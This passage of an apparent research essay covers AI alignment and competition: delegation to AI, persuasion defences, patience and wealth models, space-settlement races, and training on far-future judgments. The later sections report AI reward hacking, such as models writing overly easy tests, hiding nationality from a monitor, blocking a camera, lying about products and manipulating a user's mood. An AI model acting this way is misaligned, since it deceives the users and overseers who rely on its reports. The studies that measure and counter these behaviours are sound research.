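Isolation is the safest protection from persuasion. Some or all of the people whose judgment guides an AI could live where no rival can reach them, while the AI trades and builds on their behalf. This would be only a small competitive disadvantage once AI systems do nearly all the work, but today it would remove people from jobs that only they can do. It could also worsen their reflection by cutting them off from evidence and criticism. In the earlier model, where today's guess has a 30% chance of being right, suppose isolation reduces the chance that reflection succeeds from 80% to 60%. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if people lost less than 50% of their resources in the meantime, instead of 62.5%.

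Screened contact would preserve more of what people learn from one another. An AI would read each message before delivery and block the dangerous ones. It could check factual claims, but narrow elicitation doesn't cover whether a message is manipulative, because that question often has no unambiguous answer. Screening could also discourage honest changes of mind. If a man reaches an unusual conclusion and wants to discuss it with a friend, his AI may warn him that the friend's AI will take it as a sign that someone has manipulated him, and he may say nothing. Human moral progress would then depend partly on which conclusions the filters flagged as unusual.

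People could instead receive everything and rely on an AI adviser to point out what a message leaves out. Later corrections succeeded in the conspiracy experiments, which is encouraging. Even a brief warning can help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to an AI that tried to change their political views, some participants read a few sentences explaining that such systems can have motives of their own and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48%, without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally. Also telling them which side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference.

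But an adviser is itself a persuasive AI. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more as a result. People might be equally uncritical of their own adviser, which would be a serious weakness if a rival corrupted it or if training had taught it to please them.

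A community could also slow down change in its members' surroundings, adopting new media and new kinds of mind gradually so that people had time to learn how each one affects them. Meanwhile, its AI systems could develop the rest of the economy at full speed. People would have to give up some benefits for a long time. The community would lose little competitiveness if the economy no longer depended on them, but it would lose more with every decision that still had to wait for a human who understood the new technology.

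### Costs that shrink and costs that grow

Some of these protections, such as respirators, safer buildings and a hidden vault, need a large initial investment and only maintenance afterwards. Others cost a certain amount per person. If protecting each of eight billion people cost $1,000 a year, the total would be $8 trillion, or about 7% of a $120 trillion world economy. If the economy grew tenfold and the population stayed the same, the share would fall to about 0.7%. An AI that managed most of the world's resources could easily afford that, but the spending would be a heavy burden in the early years.

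Defence against a rival that keeps growing is different. Let H be the resources that people control and R the rival's resources. If the rival spends a fraction a of its resources on attacks, and people have to spend m dollars to counter each dollar of attack, then

share of people's resources spent on defence = m × a × R / H.

Suppose people have 99% of all resources, the rival spends a tenth of its 1% on attacks, and defence takes ten times the resources of attack. People then spend about 1% of their resources on defence. That share stays the same if both sides grow at the same rate. If the rival's resources grow to match people's, defence takes all of people's resources.

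The result depends heavily on m, which probably differs between disease and persuasion. If Scharfman and Strahle are right that AI helps biological attackers more than defenders, m will rise as AI improves, unless physical barriers make the choice of germ irrelevant. Against persuasion, m may be well below 1, since a few sentences of warning halved the effect of a whole conversation. But those experiments involved today's AI systems and people who had little at stake, so they give only a rough idea of what it would take to protect an owner targeted by a far more capable rival.

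## Saving, speed and rivals that do not stop to reflect

Besides protection, people want comfort and entertainment now, and an AI that works for them has to use resources to provide these, while a rival can put everything it has into growth. Suppose people control 99% of all resources but devote only a tenth of them to the long run, while a rival AI devotes its whole 1%. People then invest 9.9% of all resources in the long run and the AI invests 1%, so the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence over the long-run future instead of 1%.

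### Spending once and spending every year

Christiano thought that if people cared less about the long run, an unaligned AI might gain a one-time advantage of this kind, but the rest of the contest would be unchanged. Wei Dai objected that people might decide, on reflection, that they should have given the long run much more weight, in which case even a one-time loss could waste much of the universe's potential value. The size of the loss depends on how much people set aside. If they set aside a hundredth of their resources instead of a tenth, the AI would end up with about half the influence.

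Christiano worried more about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. If people gave that AI the other nine-tenths of their resources instead of spending them, it would control about 90% of everything devoted to the long run.

A lasting difference in growth is more dangerous, as the example of the two firms that started with $50 each showed. Let H and R again be the resources of people and the rival, this time at the start, and suppose the rival's grow faster by g a year. If growth is continuous, the rival draws level after

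years = ln(H / R) / g.

The table shows the result if people start with 99 units against 1, or with only the 9.9 units they set aside for the long run.

| Rival's lead in yearly growth | Years until level, from 99 to 1 | Years until level, from 9.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 4,600 | 2,300 |
| 1 percentage point | 460 | 230 |
| 10 percentage points | 46 | 23 |

Everyday spending can cause either kind of loss. Suppose investments earn 5% a year and the rival reinvests everything. If people spend 1% of their wealth each year, their wealth grows by only 4%, and the rival catches up after about 460 years. If they instead spend a fixed one unit a year out of their 99, twenty units invested at 5% would pay for that forever. The remaining 79 would grow as fast as the rival's resources, so the rival could never control more than 1.25% of the total.

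People spend almost exactly the same amount in the first year in both cases. The outcome depends on whether their wants grow with their wealth. Feeding and housing a stable population is a fixed expense, as is protecting it at a set cost per person. But people who always want to consume a certain share of their wealth will eventually fall behind a rival that consumes nothing.

### How patience builds fortunes

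In 1980 the economist Robert Becker described an economy in which households discount the future at different rates and cannot borrow against their wages. A household saves as long as the return on capital outweighs its impatience. But the return falls as capital accumulates, until only the most patient household still finds saving worthwhile. In the long run that household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. If machines did nearly all the work, those wages would be very low.

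Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied which traders survive if they also disagree about what will happen. They found that only patience and the accuracy of beliefs matter, as long as nobody could gain from a different division of resources without someone else losing. In *The Market Organism* (2006), they gave each trader in a simple economy a *survival index*:

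survival index = log β − Σ r × log(r / b)

β is the trader's discount factor, the weight she gives to consumption next year relative to this year. For each possible event, r is its true probability and b is her estimate. The sum is zero if all her estimates are right, and it grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is lower than someone else's will eventually consume almost nothing.

Suppose people and an AI trade every year on the toss of a fair coin. People judge the coin correctly but have a β of 0.96, so their index is −0.041. The AI believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time but has a β of 0.99, so its index is −0.030. The AI ends up with nearly all the wealth despite its mistake because, in the simplest version of the model, it spends only 1% of its wealth each year while people spend 4%. If the AI thought the chance of heads was 70%, its index would fall to −0.097 and people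 would end up with nearly all the wealth instead.

In this model, the losers voluntarily trade away their future because they prefer to consume now, and by their initial preferences they do well. But the later members of a delegation chain would inherit almost nothing. An aligned AI that acted on its user's impatience would sell the resources people need to carry out the far-future judgment. Wei Dai had warned that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that understands her goals and plans how to achieve them. The AI could avoid this mistake by saving on behalf of later delegates, but today's user may object if it refuses to let her spend her own money.

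The theorem assumes that traders consume something every year, so it does not strictly apply to an agent that cares only about one late outcome. But the reason patient traders win still holds, because such an agent does not want to spend anything early. In this respect, an AI that waits for a verdict should grow richer than investors who want to spend their returns this decade. It has no such advantage over an unaligned competitor, which also pursues long-run goals. If the two are equally patient, the one with more accurate forecasts has the higher index.

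A contest between AIs may not meet the model's other conditions. The model requires *complete markets*, in which traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event. Blume and Easley showed that in incomplete markets, accurate beliefs don't guarantee success, and survival can depend on other features of people's preferences, such as their attitude to risk. The results can also fail if total resources grow too quickly, which is a serious limitation in an economy that AI is transforming. The model assumes that traders always keep what they own, so its results don't cover a rival that steals a patient owner's savings.

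### What a late start costs in space

Most of the resources that anyone could ever use lie outside the solar system, and people who spend a long time thinking might reach them too late. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives a delay would lose. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, and that a computer powered by each star could simulate a vast number of human minds. On these assumptions, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10²⁹ potential human lives. If only biological humans count, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

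Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed to anyone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He thought speed would matter more to someone who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway, because people alive today may die of old age before they can benefit. A user with this view might find it hard to accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait.

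In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated how much a delay would put permanently out of reach. Because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, even light sent from Earth today can reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. That region contains some 20 billion galaxies, and its volume shrinks each year by about one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies. *94% of the universe’s galaxies are permanently beyond our reach*, an article in the science and technology magazine *Freethink*, gives a similar yearly loss of about 160 billion stars, or roughly one large galaxy.

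By Ord's estimates, a delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, a delay of 100 million years about 2%, and a delay of roughly a billion years about 20%. Ord therefore argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the spacecraft, the chance of success or the quality of what people eventually build by even one part in 5 billion. In the waiting inequality, a million years of reflection would add only about 0.0002 to c. These estimates assume that the expansion of space keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

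The calculation changes if a rival is also expanding. Suppose the rival launches its probes today and people launch equally fast ones in the same directions a million years later. People would lose 0.02% of the galaxies to the expansion of space, but the rival would reach all the others first.

### Launching first and deciding later

People might avoid this loss by sending probes before deciding what to do with the galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that this would take surprisingly few resources for an advanced civilisation. They imagine automated factories taking Mercury apart in about 31 years and turning it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm would power the launch of probes, each carrying a 30-gram machine that could copy itself on arrival, to every galaxy within reach. The table shows how many galaxies the probes could reach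 at different speeds, and how long the swarm would need to collect enough energy for the launch.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Method of braking | Galaxies within reach | Time needed to power the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

Nobody has built anything like this, and the figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If each self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, launching them with fusion rockets would use 11,400 years of the swarm's energy. Armstrong and Sandberg think the weakest parts of the design are their assumptions about dust between galaxies and rocket efficiency. But even thousands of years is short compared with the millions available for reflection, according to Ord's figures.

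The probes would not have to build anything permanent. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that even a civilisation with no plans for the universe might send "police probes", which could remain unobtrusively in place to stop others from taking it. Such probes would suit people waiting for a verdict, because they would prevent a rival from claiming a galaxy while leaving nearly all of it untouched. Those people could radio the verdict to the probes later. By Ord's estimates, a message sent 100 million years from now could still reach about 98% of the galaxies that light can reach today.

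A mistake in the probes' instructions would be hard to undo. If people discovered it a thousand years after launch, a correction sent at the speed of light would take another 4,000 years to catch a probe travelling at 80% of light speed, and about 99,000 years to catch one travelling at 99%. The correction would help only if the probe still accepted it. Ord also notes that a civilisation spread over such distances would have to guard against its values drifting far from its original aims. An early launch therefore keeps the galaxies available to people only if the machines that hold them keep acting on people's behalf for a very long time.

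### Burning resources for speed

A race could also destroy much of what the competitors hope to gain. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who settle around a star, build new ships and send them to more distant stars. If nobody can enforce a claim to unsettled stars, only the colonists who keep up the highest average speed stay at the frontier. Those who stop to enjoy a place, or save some of its resources for later, fall behind. After many generations, the frontier settlers will be those whose habits suit expansion, whatever the first colonists wanted. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson adds that competition may favour faster and riskier probes, because each has a chance of reaching an enormous unclaimed territory first.

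Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that this kind of selection would have time to work. Their probes fly directly to distant galaxies, so two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star. If one lineage launched 10% more probes per colony than another, it would have 21% more colonies after two generations. After a hundred generations, which is closer to the number Hanson's argument needs, it would have almost 14,000 times as many.

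The few-generation model does not try to make the probes as fast as possible. *Space races*, a later study of rapid settlement, points out that competitive pressure might therefore lead to different strategies. It examines whether even very aggressive expanders would leave significant resources behind.

A small advantage in speed can outweigh a long head start. Suppose a rival's probes travel at 80% of light speed, and people launch theirs a thousand years later at 80.8%. People's probes overtake the rival's after about 100,000 years, when both are about 80,000 light years from Earth. Almost all reachable galaxies are much farther away. If the rival's probes are the faster ones, launching first gains people very little.

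But extra speed takes far more energy as probes approach the speed of light. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions about antimatter rockets, increasing a probe's speed from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about 27 times as much launch energy, partly because the probe has to carry more fuel for braking. On a journey of a billion light years, the faster probe would arrive about nine million years earlier, ignoring the expansion of space. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% increases the launch energy by a further factor of about 25 and saves only another 900,000 years. Dust also does more damage at higher speeds, so more probes would fail.

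The first of these increases would be worth the energy to almost anyone. It would raise the energy needed for the whole launch from 2.3 hours of the swarm's output to about two and a half days, not counting the extra failures. People who want to use the galaxies for something would eventually stop spending energy on more speed, because they would value the energy more than an earlier arrival. A rival that wanted only to arrive first would not have this reason to stop.

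### Locust-like values

In his July 2025 talk, Carlsmith used the term *locusts* for agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. People can copy most of a paperclip maker's plan because both want to have resources left at the end, a goal that locusts don't share. Carlsmith imagines a locust arriving at a new galaxy and burning most of it to reach the next galaxy 1% faster. Neither people nor a paperclip maker could copy this strategy without destroying the resources they were competing for.

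Locusts would also be unusually hard to negotiate with. Two paperclip makers in a wasteful race would both gain from agreeing to slow down, but a locust would gain nothing because it likes the waste for its own sake. An arms race would be similarly hard to end by agreement if one side enjoyed building weapons. People would have to stop locusts from arising or growing powerful, by agreement among everyone else or by force.

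Carlsmith admits that the example is "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose the rival's values from all possible values and picked the ones that cause the most trouble. But he thinks competition may push ordinary agents in this direction. A company that comes to value growth for its own sake, rather than as a way to serve its owners, may expand faster than one that still pays them. Such a company would be only partly locust-like, but Carlsmith expects that even a mild preference for growth could bring an advantage. People might therefore face the problem long before anyone sends a probe to another galaxy.

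The loss might not be total, because locusts that build spaceships and solve new problems would probably have to be highly intelligent. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether every mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. If every such mind is, a universe of locusts would contain a lot of experience, though not necessarily pleasant experience. He does not find this reassuring enough to accept unlimited competition, since the result could be far worse than an empty universe.

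An audience member asked Carlsmith what would happen if people kept locusts from arising on Earth but then met some from elsewhere. He answered that people would probably lose to a fully developed locust civilisation, but he guesses that life is so rare that there may be nobody else to meet. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies, and people have found no sign of any. This is weak evidence for Carlsmith's guess, because some civilisations might choose to stay hidden, though a locust would have little reason to.

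One reply beneath Carlsmith's talk argues that he overestimates the danger. The commenter thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that conflict in space would favour defenders, because an attacker has to carry weapons across enormous distances while whoever holds a galaxy can use its resources for defence. Locusts might take everything if attackers win, but they can't take galaxies that other people have settled if defenders nearly always win. The commenter therefore expects unrestricted competition with locusts to lose about 20% of the value of the future on average, but agrees that people would need serious safeguards while they were unsure which side had the advantage.

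Even if the 80% estimate is right, the loss could be much larger than 20%, because strong defences protect only the galaxies people already hold, not those they have yet to reach. A locust that reached a galaxy first could defend it as easily as anyone else, at least if it kept enough resources to do so. Strong defences therefore make early arrival more valuable, which helps people who launch police probes at once but hurts those who reflect before launching anything. The same commenter lists this as a separate danger, warning that a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect.

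Attackers might also be able to destroy what they cannot capture. The commenter mentions *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread and destroy everything it reached. If agents could trigger it deliberately, someone with very few resources could ruin the future for everyone unless there were safeguards almost everywhere. A race would make it harder to put those safeguards in place in time.

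### Recklessness and scruples

Even rivals with ordinary values can benefit from a lack of caution. Carlsmith suggests that less reflective agents may have an advantage even if they are making a mistake by their own standards. For example, an agent that would be horrified by enormous suffering might choose a plan that causes it, because it never thought about that consequence.

Recklessness usually leads to losses, and its effect on other people depends on who bears them. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of doubling whatever he stakes and a 40% chance of losing it. A cautious gambler who stakes a fifth of his money each time typically has about 1.2 times his starting money after ten rounds. One who stakes everything each time has only a 0.6% chance of having anything left, but if he does, he has 1,024 times his starting money.

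A careful humanity could reasonably hope to outlast a single reckless rival of this kind. But if there were a thousand reckless rivals, each taking a separate gamble, about six would survive, and together they would have around 6,200 times what one of them started with. A thousand cautious gamblers would together have about 1,500 times that starting amount. If all the reckless rivals depended on the same gamble, however, there would be a 99.4% chance that none survived.

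Some gambles risk everyone's resources instead of only the gambler's. Suppose a developer can launch probes ten years early by accepting a 5% chance of destroying all life on Earth. By Bostrom's estimate, avoiding that risk would be worth a delay of more than 50 million years. But if a reckless developer takes the gamble while a careful one waits, the careful one falls behind in the 95% of cases where the gamble succeeds and is destroyed along with everyone else in the other 5%. Its caution brings no benefit unless it can persuade or compel the reckless developer to wait too.

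Moral limits can rule out more than lying and stealing. Carlsmith points out that the most effective strategies might involve exploitation or tyranny. Carlsmith also worries that the past hundred years may be too small a sample of the possible political strategies to justify the comfort people sometimes take from the success of liberal societies in that time, and that strategies less compatible with people's values might prove more competitive.

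Another audience member thought competition could reward goodness, because companies succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to what people want in proportion to what they can pay. If most buyers were AIs that wanted staples and paperclips, the market would supply those efficiently. Competition can therefore help an aligned AI that already manages a large share of the world's wealth, since many businesses will want to serve its users. It helps much less if spending or impatience has reduced that share.

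Scruples can still help a competitor. A party with a record of keeping its promises may be able to borrow money or form alliances more easily than one that betrays its partners when it would benefit. This advantage lasts only as long as a party needs partners, and a rival that could run an entire economy by itself would not need any.

Reflection need not slow an aligned AI much, because the AI can keep working while people think. Delays arise when people want to judge an action before the AI takes it. Suppose people were unsure whether the minds controlling their probes could suffer, and spent ten years investigating before they allowed a launch. A rival that launched without investigating would be ten years ahead in every direction. If both had equally fast probes and defenders usually won, people could lose nearly every galaxy they had hoped to reach. Using simpler probes that almost certainly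 could not suffer would avoid the delay, but those probes might be slower or less able to defend the galaxies they reached.

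## Training an AI on judgments that lie far in the future

In *reinforcement learning*, a standard training method, a system tries an action, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. It may need millions of these scores, and each has to arrive during training. Judgments made centuries from now will come too late, so the AI has to learn from predictions of those judgments or from people who can judge sooner.

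*How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, an online discussion, describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to train an AI on judgments that lie far in the future. Developers would train a system on how much people like the actions it proposes. This would be ordinary training on human feedback if people knew everything the system knew. If the system knew more, people would first elicit the key facts from it. Whether the AI learned to gather resources for people or to please them would depend on who scored its actions and when.

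### Three ways to score a plan

Suppose an AI will manage a woman's savings of $100,000 for a year. It can run a business with the money, which would leave her with $120,000 and a few complaints. Or it can neglect the money and work on improving her mood, which would leave her with $80,000 but convinced that she has never been better off.

If the woman judges in *foresight*, the AI predicts where each plan leads and she scores the predictions today, before it acts. If she judges in *hindsight*, the AI carries out a plan and she scores the result a year later. In the delegation chain, the AI instead predicts what she will be like next week if it follows neither plan, and how that near-future delegate would score each one.

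The table gives invented scores out of 10, assuming that the AI describes the outcomes honestly.

| Judge | Run the business | Work on her mood |
|---|---|---|
| The woman today | 8 | 1 |
| The woman a year later, living with the result | 7 | 10 |
| The woman next week, in a world where neither happened | 8 | 1 |

To see why hindsight gives a different answer, let w(a) be the world that follows from action a, and let J(w) be the score that judge J gives to world w. Then

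foresight score = J₀(w(a))

hindsight score = Jₐ(w(a))

delegate's score = J′(w(a))

J₀ is the user today, Jₐ is the user after the AI has taken action a, and J′ is a delegate from some other world. When Jₐ judges the action in hindsight, the action has affected both the world and the judge, so the AI can raise its score by changing either one.

It may well be easier for an AI to change the judge than to get better results, as Christiano and colleagues warn. A business has to outdo other businesses, whose AIs may be just as capable, while an AI that tries to change its own user's mood may meet no resistance.

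This can happen even if the AI starts with no tendency to deceive. Suppose that, early in training, an extra hour on the business raises the hindsight score by 0.1 points and an extra hour on the woman's mood raises it by 0.5. Training will reinforce the work on her mood until the AI does little else. The AI will score very well but have few resources, and it will lose to any rival that spent the same hours on business.

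### Taking the judge out of the outcome

Christiano and colleagues propose a remedy called decoupled evaluation. It is a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which they credit to a 2018 work by the AI researcher Tom Everitt. In the savings example, a judge from outside the outcome can see how little the contented woman has left.

The outside judge still relies on the AI's description of that future, so she would approve of a fake description if the AI gave her one. Jonathan Uesato, a machine-learning researcher who has worked on decoupled training, therefore suggests using decoupling to protect the judge and narrow elicitation to protect the evidence. The evidence should be basic enough that nobody could corrupt it without blatant tampering, which honest answers would expose. Christiano mostly agreed and added that basic evidence includes people living normally, eating normal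 food and breathing normal air.

A drawback of decoupling is that the judge may want different things from anyone in the world she is judging. People a century from now might have good reasons to be glad they gave up private houses, but a judge who loves her house would rate their world lower. Christiano and colleagues count this among several serious complications, though they think the basic idea can probably work.

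Some manipulation leaves no sign that a judge could notice. Christiano and colleagues imagine a user who watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer to promote paperclips. Five years later, she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her life to making them. This looks innocent because she seems to have changed her mind after years of thought. Narrow elicitation does not help because she has no theory of how different advertisements affect her values differently, so an AI could honestly treat the difference as random.

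One proposal is to average a person's future judgment with the judgments she would have made if her life had gone differently. Suppose she could watch any of 1,000 advertisements and has no preference among them today. One of them would lead her to rate a world full of paperclips 10 out of 10, and after any of the others she would rate it 0. The AI is judged by her average rating, which is 0.01, so it would gain almost nothing by steering her towards that one advertisement. This method doesn't require anyone to know how the advertisement works, or even that it is manipulative.

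But an unusual conclusion can also be right. People might, for example, reason well only in air much like Earth's and slowly go mad in other mixtures of gases, without anyone noticing the cause. If the AI considered 1,000 mixtures and people went mad in 990 of them, the average would mostly reflect the judgments of mad people. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let evidence that one situation is closest to the conditions in which humans evolved override the average. They would not simply trust whatever happens by default, because an attacker may already have influenced it.

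All of this relies on answering *counterfactual* questions like those the delegation chain raises, such as what the user would have concluded if she had seen a different advertisement. The hardest concern what a rival or a later copy of the AI might have done differently, because these agents are also comparing options. An AI might also know that an attacker exists without being able to list the attacks the attacker considered. Christiano and colleagues find it fairly plausible that counterfactuals will remain an open problem even if someone solves narrow elicitation.

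### How hindsight creeps back in

Even people who score plans in advance can end up relying on hindsight, a problem Uesato calls "hindsight creep". One cause is that a predicted future may contain technologies, ideologies and kinds of society so unfamiliar that today's judges have no idea whether it is good. They may be tempted to rank it by whether its inhabitants seem happy. The score then depends on people inside the outcome, and the AI can raise it by manipulating them.

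The same thing happens if the evidence consists of other people's opinions. Suppose developers train a model to predict a written evaluation by someone living in each future, instead of what a camera there would show. Today's judge can only repeat that evaluation, even though she reads it before the AI acts. In the savings example, she would learn that her future self will score the two plans 7 and 10, but nothing about the $120,000 and the $80,000.

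Uesato argues that decoupling only shifts this difficulty to the outside delegate, who won't rely on the inhabitants' judgment and so has to understand their world herself. That world may be as strange to her as it is to people today. An AI trained this way can compete only if its judges can recognise a good plan. Uesato thinks it more promising to use predictions only for well-defined, observable facts, and to rely for the rest on people who use AI systems to help them understand the proposed actions. He doubts that this would work for arbitrarily powerful AI, but sees a good chance that it would stay competitive for a very long time, including after AI has begun to transform the world.

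Christiano replied that the judgments should not be very hard, because each person would only have to judge a short way ahead. He would not expect to be able to tell for himself whether someone in 2030 was doing well, so he would ask a person in 2029, after relying on a person in 2028 to confirm that things were going well in 2029. Each judgment would be about as hard as an everyday choice about tomorrow. People's reasoning would not have to improve as fast as their AI did, since the AI would protect them while they took their time.

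Christiano would have people decide in advance which influences they want and let only those shape their views, so they wouldn't have to work out which influences are manipulative. He acknowledged that it may be hard to separate welcome influence from manipulation, a difficulty Wei Dai has often raised. People's views develop largely through contact with other people, who are also competing with one another and may have AI advisers.

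The reply is convincing if each year is much like the one before. If AI compressed a century of change into a year, people could hand over every few days instead, but each extra handover would add a chance to choose badly. They could also keep their own surroundings stable while AI systems changed the rest of the economy. The delegates would then understand one another well but know less and less about the economy in which their AI was competing. Christiano himself is not very confident that people will become the kind of people they would want to defer to, even if alignment is no longer a worry.

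### Present wishes and considered ones

Wei Dai saw a tension between respecting what users want now, even when they are mistaken, and succeeding in the long run. Christiano answered that the AI should serve people's preferences on reflection. The discussion that followed was confusing enough that one participant listed six senses in which a preference could be short-term or long-term.

Another asked whether an AI that served people's short-term preferences would feed them sweets, since people like the taste and refuse them mostly for the sake of their later health. Christiano said it would not, because by short-term preferences he means preferences about what happens soon, and people can base these on what will follow much later. For example, a user may want to be healthy, well informed and in control of her company next year because of where that will lead.

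Even when a user only wants to stay in control, an AI has to consider what she would think on reflection. She may believe that she runs her company when her AI actually makes every decision. Training the AI on her present opinion would again teach it to please her, which it could do by preserving that belief. But she wants actual control, and she would recognise whether she had it if she understood the situation.

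Participants pointed out that people who have reflected will disagree with their present selves about many things, which is the purpose of reflection. An AI that sided with the reflective user would therefore often displease the present one. Christiano expected that a well-calibrated AI with a good understanding of people would be right on average about how much control its users want. Being right on average is reassuring for many small decisions, but much less so for a single irreversible one. He acknowledged that a particular process of reflection could go wrong, for example by making someone selfish. He still thinks an ideal process is the best guide available, because people can make any better method part of it.

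Wei Dai also distinguished actions whose reasons a user understands from actions she can only evaluate, for example with other AI systems checking parts of the argument. This matters for competitiveness because an AI limited to actions its user understands could not copy a superhuman strategy. It could if she only had to evaluate its actions, but she would then have to trust the evaluation.

### Resources that overseers cannot value

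Nobody can directly score an AI against preferences that its users have not yet formed. Wei Dai asked whether it might be impossible to train an AI on those preferences, and Christiano agreed. Those preferences depend on how good a situation really is, and an AI may know a lot about this that its trainers cannot get it to reveal.

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) loosely defines information as accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right also happens to provide it. All other information is inaccessible. For example, people can check what Alice will say next but not what she is thinking, and what a bank statement shows but not always who really controls the account. A model may need a detailed picture of Alice's thoughts to predict her words, but it would need extra machinery to put that picture into language people understand.

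An AI could put its users at a serious disadvantage if its training covered only accessible facts. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by running experiments on easily measured quantities. It would use up everything it did not measure. It would lose its customers' goodwill, its software would become impossible to maintain, its research would stop and nobody would want to work there. He fears that people who direct a superhuman business by such measures would lose to competitors just as quickly.

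Suppose one plan brings in $10 million in cash, while another brings in $6 million and the trust of a supplier, which will be worth a further $8 million over the next decade. If overseers can see only the cash, they will train their AI to choose the first plan. A rival that recognises the value of trust will choose the second and end up $4 million ahead. The rival could also offer the overseers' AI deals that look profitable but carry hidden costs.

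The rival AI's developers may not see the value of trust either, so the rival would have to acquire a goal that makes trust useful. Christiano suggests that an AI trained to collect reward over 50 minutes might generalise to collecting it over 50 years. Almost any goal over that timescale would give it a reason to build influence, including kinds of influence that no human had scored. People are in a harder position because they need one particular quantity to be accessible, how well their own lives are going, while the danger arises if any long-run goal that benefits from influence is accessible.

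Christiano says he does not know whether short-term training carries over to long-term predictions. If it does, aligned AI systems would also benefit. The possible remedies he mentions include using an earlier version of a model to check a later one, and designing training so that finding the truth takes less computation than producing a convincing answer. In 2020 he saw no obvious way forward. The 2021 work on eliciting latent knowledge addresses much the same problem.

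### Training on approval alone

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method that relies on foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected rewards later.

In MONA, a person or model overseeing the agent estimates how useful each action will be, and the agent learns to maximise

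reward now + the overseer's approval.

The agent can still carry out long plans, because the overseer approves of steps that look useful for the future. But it gains nothing from setting up a later trick that the overseer did not foresee. The method aims to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through several steps that together produce something its designers did not want.

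In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received one reward if the tests were correct and another if the program passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. If the task was to recognise isosceles triangles, for example, every test might have the answer "yes", so a program that always returned "yes" would pass. Under MONA, the model's choice of tests earned no reward from the program's later success, and the model wrote better tests. It earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

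The same model also handled invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and the monitor rarely detected this. The model's decisions changed when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. The MONA model ignored nationality and scored about as well as possible without it.

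In a small grid world used to test longer plans, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the task. An agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compared the published results for ideal approval with those from a version in which a model learned from examples which actions to approve of.

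| Training | Blocks the camera | Does what designers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval usually failed to do anything useful. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. But the ideal overseer in the second row already knows the value of every position, and nobody judging the far future will have comparable knowledge.

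MONA stopped working when approval depended on actual outcomes. In a variation of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had an unchanging copy of the model complete each application and used the copy's result as the approval score. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the copy detected the hint. The researchers describe this signal as conceptually related to decoupled approval, so the delegation scheme may fail in the same way if the agent can influence how the score is produced, even though someone other than the agent produces it.

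The delegation scheme also differs from MONA in what the judge has to understand. MONA restricts the agent to steps whose value the overseer can see. Christiano and colleagues want to use plans that no human can follow, and have people judge the predicted results. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by safety, and place approval based on simulated results of the AI's own plan just above ordinary reinforcement learning. A delegate who judges predicted worlds is giving much the same kind of approval. She would have to rely on honest answers and decoupling to protect her, where a MONA overseer is protected by understanding each step.

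### Training on simulated consequences

Other researchers have found that hindsight can make an AI more honest. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to give advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. A customer might want an 8K television when none of the three on sale is 8K. If customers rate the chatbot immediately after the conversation, it can earn a high rating by claiming that one of the televisions is 8K.

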